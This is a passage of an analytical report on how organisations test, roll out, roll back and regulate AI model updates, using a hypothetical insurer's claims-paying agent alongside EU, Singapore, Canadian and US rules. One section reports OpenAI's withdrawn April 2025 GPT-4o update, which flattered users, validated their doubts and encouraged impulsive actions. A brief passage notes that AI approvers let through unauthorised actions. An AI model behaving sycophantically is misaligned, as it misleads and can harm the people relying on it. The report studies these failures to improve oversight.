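Formatting caused nearly all of the last drop, which shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might not care about such differences, but the insurer's payment service might reject "$340" if it requires "340.00".

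The insurer should therefore run the old and new models several times on the same test claims and list the claims that the new model handles worse. If the new model corrects 20 of the old model's errors on 1,000 claims and makes 15 new ones, its accuracy is half a percentage point higher. The upgrade could still be unacceptable if all 15 new errors are on translated bills.

Checking only the claims on which the new model has low confidence would miss some of the errors the update introduced. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several warning signs across five updates and found that none worked best on every kind of task. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but not on harder mathematics or code.

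### New thresholds and where to restart

The insurer chose its 97% threshold for the old model. Suppose the new model assigns a confidence between 97% and 98% to 1,000 claims a day and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewing a claim with that error rate saves $3, so keeping the old threshold would cost the insurer $3,000 a day. The insurer also needs to measure the handlers' catch rate again, because they have learned to spot the old model's mistakes.

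A reasonable rule is to restart the rollout at the earliest stage whose evidence the change has undermined. The insurer's rules might look like this:

| Change | Restart at |
|---|---|
| Small correction to the prompt | Replay test, then 1% of claims |
| Next version of the same model | Replay test and shadow operation, then 1% |
| Model from another provider, or a new tool for the agent | Replay test and shadow operation, then advice only |

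Sixty days is a tight schedule for replacing a model, because the insurer's audits take seven weeks to find duplicate payments, which leaves 11 days for everything else. The insurer should start testing a successor when the provider releases it, without waiting for a retirement notice.

### Approving future changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, because a manufacturer that needs a new approval for every update may stop improving its software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

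The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives such a plan three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- **Description of modifications:** a short list of specific changes, such as retraining the model on newer images.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set beforehand.
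- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

If an update misses a pass mark, the plan no longer covers it, and the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before releasing it.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, used such a plan to replace its model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the original in subgroups of patients.

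These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. Freyer and colleagues point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that its flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. An insurer can't know what its provider's next model will be like, but it can foresee the replacement, so it could write an internal plan with pass marks for the new model.

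The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A substantial modification is a change made after the system's release that the original assessment did not foresee, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how unclear it is which changes count as a "substantial modification" under the Act. Extending a tool that screens job applicants to internal promotions would probably count. If the supplier swaps in a newer general-purpose model and accuracy changes significantly, whether that counts depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the swap. The European Commission was still preparing guidance in June 2026.

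Schnurr also describes a hospital in which one system's risk score sets the alarm level of another. An update makes the score more accurate, but the second system may then miss patients because its developers tuned it to the old scores. This can happen even if neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

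OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results.

OpenAI initially said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial had a similar weakness, since it measured whether people liked the answers. The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged a new model by customer satisfaction, because customers it overpays may be satisfied.

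OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI owned both versions and ran the service itself, so an insurer that rents its model should not assume it could reverse a change faster.

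Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, try some updates first on volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

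### Correcting what the system has already done

OpenAI's rollback changed ChatGPT's later answers, but people had already received the earlier advice. Undoing a system's past actions is a separate task from rolling it back, and can take much longer. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped its automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but did not finish reviewing past cases until 2017.

Suppose prompt 18 did cause the insurer's agent to stop searching for earlier claims. The insurer returns to prompt 17 on the evening of 21 April, after 52 days and about 477,000 payments. Its log records the prompt version and every tool call, so it can narrow these down:

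1. Select every payment made under prompt 18.
2. Keep those with no search for earlier claims. If the agent skipped the search 97% of the time, about 463,000 remain.
3. Have a program run the missing searches. At two duplicate payments a day, it should find about 104.
4. Send those cases to handlers, who decide whether each is a duplicate and what to do about it.
5. Record each correction as a new entry linked to the original.

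The insurer should also check a sample of payments from before 1 March, in case the fault is older than the prompt. If the log didn't record the version and tool calls, handlers might have to reopen all 477,000 files.

The right remedy depends on the error. The insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim, with interest. If it has paid a garage twice, it can ask for the money back. It may be fairer to write off a small overpayment to a customer who acted honestly. A false fraud finding takes more work to correct, because the insurer must also correct any copies it has sent to other companies and reverse any price increase that followed. Bulk corrections can go wrong too, so they should be subject to the same payment caps and begin with a small batch.

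### Rollbacks that nobody has rehearsed

A rollback is possible only if the earlier model is still available. Once Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.5, an insurer that has moved to its successor can't go back through Anthropic's own service. It must either switch to another model, which it must have tested beforehand, or return the decisions to its handlers.

Handlers could not take over everything at short notice. At ten minutes a claim, 10,000 claims a day would need 208 handlers, four times as many as the insurer needs for the 2,500 they usually decide. Its existing handlers may also be out of practice at simple claims if the system has decided them for a year. The 300 random checks a day can help them stay in practice if they decide each claim without seeing the system's answer.

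Returning to an old version can cause new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive models on judging relevance and found that going back after a successful upgrade can break substantially more cases than the upgrade did. The insurer's old prompt may also predate a change in the policy wording or in the format of the claims register. The insurer should therefore run the fallback version on recent claims every month or so.

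Developers who have been through one model retirement do not seem better prepared for the next. Kim found 85 projects that had faced at least two, and 73% of their migrations were late, both the first time and afterwards. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason to schedule rehearsals instead of relying on experience. In a rehearsal, the insurer could return 1% of claims to the previous version and another 1% to handlers for a day, then measure how long the switch took, how many claims went wrong and whether staff could find every affected claim in the log.

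## What rules require and what organisations do

Most of the safeguards in the insurer's plan would be voluntary, even in the EU. The AI Act's duties on logs, testing and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, and the only insurance uses it lists as high-risk are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. A system that pays windscreen claims is not listed, although an AI system that rated the claims handlers' performance would be. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to the windscreen system if the system makes significant decisions about people by itself, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most insurers to test and approve changes to their software.

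Rules elsewhere differ in whom they cover and how much force they have:

| Rules | Who follows them | Force | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of listed systems | Law, with fines | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Binding inside government | April 2019 |
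| Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisors' expectations | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Any organisation that deploys agents | Voluntary | January 2026, updated in May |
| SR 26-2, a letter from the US Federal Reserve | Banks | Guidance without enforceable standards | April 2026 |

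### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Stand-alone systems got another 16 months. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the areas affected, though not every AI system in those areas is high-risk. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, got an extra year.

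The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and guidance were late, and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Companies therefore faced a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and keeping the original date would have risked significantly increasing their costs.

The European Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text replaced this with fixed dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. A recital in the regulation urges the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but recitals only give the reasons for an EU law and create no duties.

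One objection to the delay is that it treats all the safeguards alike. Without a European standard, a company may not know exactly which log entries will satisfy an inspector, but it can still keep a log, name the people who oversee the system and test it before use. Job applicants whom an AI system rejects in 2027 will lack these protections unless another law supplies them. Companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 also benefit less from it.

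Older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding working products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improvements.

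The exemption may not last long for systems built on rented language models, because the supplier may retire the model. The regulation does not settle whether replacing a model after the cut-off date counts as a significant change to the design. The related term "substantial modification" is just as unclear, as Schnurr's examples showed.

### What the Omnibus changes for other systems

Two of the amendments affect the insurer even though its windscreen system is not high-risk. The AI Act previously required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff learn about it, but the law explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. The insurer could comply by training its handlers without checking whether they had become better at spotting the system's mistakes.

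The other amendment makes it easier to test for discrimination. An insurer that wants to know whether its system wrongly refuses more claims from one ethnic group needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The new Article 4a allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The conditions are strict:

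- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The insurer limits and documents access to the data, and passes them to nobody else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

Article 4a permits this testing for systems like the insurer's but does not require it. An insurer that never checks its refusals for bias does not breach the article, although it may still break discrimination law if those refusals are biased.

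### Unfinished standards

Companies are waiting for harmonised standards because following one gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. These are standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider can comply without one, but it then has to provide its own evidence that its logs are good enough.

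The two logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 (international) and prEN 18229-1 (European), were still drafts in June 2026. Even when finished, the international standard will give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it. The European draft leaves much of the log's contents to the provider, so the finished version may not specify whether to record, for example, which files a reviewer opened.

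Official guidance will arrive close to the deadlines. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the plans that providers must write for monitoring their systems after sale, three months before the duties start for stand-alone systems. Makers of products such as medical devices will have more time, because the guidelines on combining the AI Act with existing product rules are due by 1 August 2027, a year before their deadline.

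### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

MAS issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, so they would cover the windscreen system if the insurer were in Singapore. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that, under the guidelines, boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear accountability and set the firm's appetite for risk. Firms should also manage the risks of AI they buy from others. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) adds that firms should assess and manage risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk.

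According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts of the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls and staff capability apply from 7 October 2028. The order makes sense, because a firm has to know which AI systems it uses and who answers for them before it can choose controls for each. But for a year, an insurer could have a responsible executive and a written policy for an agent without meeting the expectations for testing and monitoring it.

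In its November 2025 draft, MAS had proposed a shorter transition period of 12 months for the whole document, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Waystone's *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists testing before deployment, audit trails, monitoring and change management among the draft's controls. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) also mentions human oversight.

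Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when assessing an institution's risk. This can be a strong incentive to comply for a firm that needs its regulator's goodwill. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents, so additions to the current text are likely.

IMDA's separate framework covers agents in more detail but is voluntary. It recommends limiting agents' tools, data and autonomy from the start, deciding when a person must approve their actions, testing them before use, and rolling them out gradually.

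### US banks and the exclusion of agents

From 2011, US banks relied on a letter called SR 11-7 to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. It advised them to have models validated by people who had not built them, to compare predictions with outcomes, and to keep monitoring models in use. SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026. The new letter sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI.

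Under the exclusion, a conventional model that scores loan applications is covered by the guidance, but an agent that reads the same applications and recommends the same decisions is not, even though its errors are harder to predict. Banks still have a general legal duty to operate safely and soundly, so they cannot use agents without controls, but each bank has to work out what those controls should be.

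US regulators planned a request for information about these systems. The request would collect comments from banks and the public but impose no duties. Until regulators issue any new guidance, banks will have to choose their own safeguards, and may later find that examiners expected different ones.

### Canada's rules for its own departments

Canada's directive applies to the government rather than companies. Before a federal department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment. This questionnaire assigns the system to one of four levels, based on how severe, long-lasting and hard to reverse the effects of its decisions could be.

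At the two lower levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, people must be involved at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. Departments also have to test their data for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to appeal. From the second level up, experts must review the system, and the department must publish at least a summary of their reviews.

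The directive covers software that only assists an official, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. Its main weakness is that it sets no standard for the quality of the human decision. Michigan's fraud findings would probably have reached one of the higher levels in Canada, because the penalties could do lasting damage. The directive would then have required a person to make each finding, but Michigan's investigators made many wrong findings too. Testing, expert review and monitoring would have been more likely to expose the bad decision tree.

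### The safeguards compared

The next table shows what the rules require when an organisation uses an AI agent. It omits SR 26-2, which excludes agents. The MAS entries reflect the controls in its draft.

| Safeguard | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Canada's directive | MAS guidelines | Singapore's framework for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logs** | Required, for at least six months | Required: departments document decisions | Expected: audit trails | Advised as part of monitoring |
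| **Hard limits** | A way to stop the system is required, but no caps | Backup plans required at higher levels, but no caps | Left to firms | Advised: limits on tools, data and autonomy |
| **Human review** | Effective oversight required | Final human decision required at higher levels | Expected | Advised at important points |
| **Testing** | Required, against measures set in advance | Required before launch, including for bias | Expected before deployment | Advised |
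| **Staged introduction** | Absent, though providers must monitor systems after sale | Absent, though departments must monitor results | Monitoring and change management expected | Advised |

Staged rollout has the least legal support of these safeguards, even though it would have contained the CrowdStrike crash. The AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, and the Omnibus extends this option to more products. But a provider may also release a system from the laboratory to all its customers at once.

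Hard limits are nearly as neglected. Neither the AI Act nor Canada's directive requires caps on payments like the caps US stockbrokers must set on orders. An agent with a stop switch could satisfy both and still make 4,000 payments before anyone stopped it.

When the rules require a safeguard, they let the organisation decide how strong it should be. The AI Act requires testing against measures and thresholds that the provider defines, but it sets no maximum error rate and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. This flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers both border checks and job applications, but it means that two compliant systems can offer very different protection.

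### What organisations do in practice

MAS reviewed how key banks used AI in 2024 and spoke with other firms before writing its guidelines. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, it concluded that firms' risk management varies in maturity. MAS proposed a transition period for this reason. An insurer cannot learn from this conclusion how many of its competitors have, for example, a working stop switch.

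Some narrower counts suggest that organisations often lack safeguards that require planning ahead. Few AI medical devices come with an approved plan for future changes, and most migrations in Kim's study of open-source projects were late. Neither finding describes companies in general, and some manufacturers may have no changes to plan for.

People don't always use the safeguards available to them, such as approval prompts. Every Claude Code user can review an agent's actions, but many choose to skip the permission checks. If a survey asked these users' employers whether human approval was available, all of them could truthfully say yes.

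People's own accounts of how careful they are are also unreliable. If Wu and colleagues had asked developers only how they reviewed code, many who approve an agent's actions without looking closely would have seemed like careful supervisors.

A useful survey would therefore include questions about results. In March, the insurer paid for the same windscreen twice, even though it could have answered yes to every question in the middle column.

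| Safeguard | Question that is easy to answer yes to | Question that shows whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Do you log AI decisions? | How long did it take to retrieve the full record of a decision from five months ago? |
| Limits | Do you limit what the system can do? | What is the most it could pay out before someone stopped it? |
| Human review | Does a person check uncertain cases? | What share of planted errors did reviewers catch last quarter? |
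| Testing | Did you test the system before launch? | How many test cases had answers that someone had checked independently? |
| Rollback | Can you return to an earlier version? | When did you last do it, and how long did it take? |

Regulators are better placed than researchers to ask such questions, because firms may be reluctant to tell outsiders if their reviewers miss half the errors. Regulators could publish the results as industry-wide ranges without naming firms.

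### Binding detail now or later

Financial firms generally prefer broad principles. In its response to the MAS draft, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and financial stability. Tan reports that respondents to the consultation strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, also defended that approach as a way for firms to adapt their practices as AI evolves.

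The history of approval prompts supports them. A rule requiring a person to approve every command from a coding agent would have mandated a check that most testers in Anthropic's study failed. Yang and colleagues showed that AI approvers also let through many unauthorised actions, though before their study, requiring an AI classifier instead might have looked like an obvious improvement. Either rule would have forced companies to rely on a method with a serious weakness that regulators did not yet know about.

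Detailed rules also cost small companies more, relative to their size. The Omnibus therefore lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified form of quality management previously open only to the smallest. It also removes the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template, so providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

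The strongest reason not to wait is that some mistakes can't be corrected later. An insurer that chooses a poor threshold can change it next month and reopen the affected claims, but only if it kept the records. If it never logged which prompt was in use or whether the agent searched for earlier claims, no later rule can recover that information. Detailed binding rules are therefore much easier to justify for logs than for thresholds or the layout of an approval screen. A short list of compulsory fields, such as the version, the tool calls and the person who approved the action, would probably remain useful whatever future models can do.

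Regulators also learn little while they wait unless companies publish results, such as error rates, during that time. The new EU dates do not depend on anyone collecting such figures, so although companies will have had 16 more months of practice by December 2027, regulators may not know much more about which safeguards worked.

International bodies are still at an early stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, has consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority focused its specific comments on the risks of AI agents. Common definitions would help, because insurers' error rates are hard to compare if they count different things as errors.

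A rule can also require a safeguard without fixing its value. US stockbrokers, for example, must have limits but choose the amounts themselves. A similar rule for payment agents could require the insurer to set a daily cap and explain in writing how it chose $3 million. Knight Capital was subject to the stockbrokers' rule when it suffered its losses, so a written explanation would not be enough. The regulator would also need to see the result of a test in which the insurer tried to exceed its cap.
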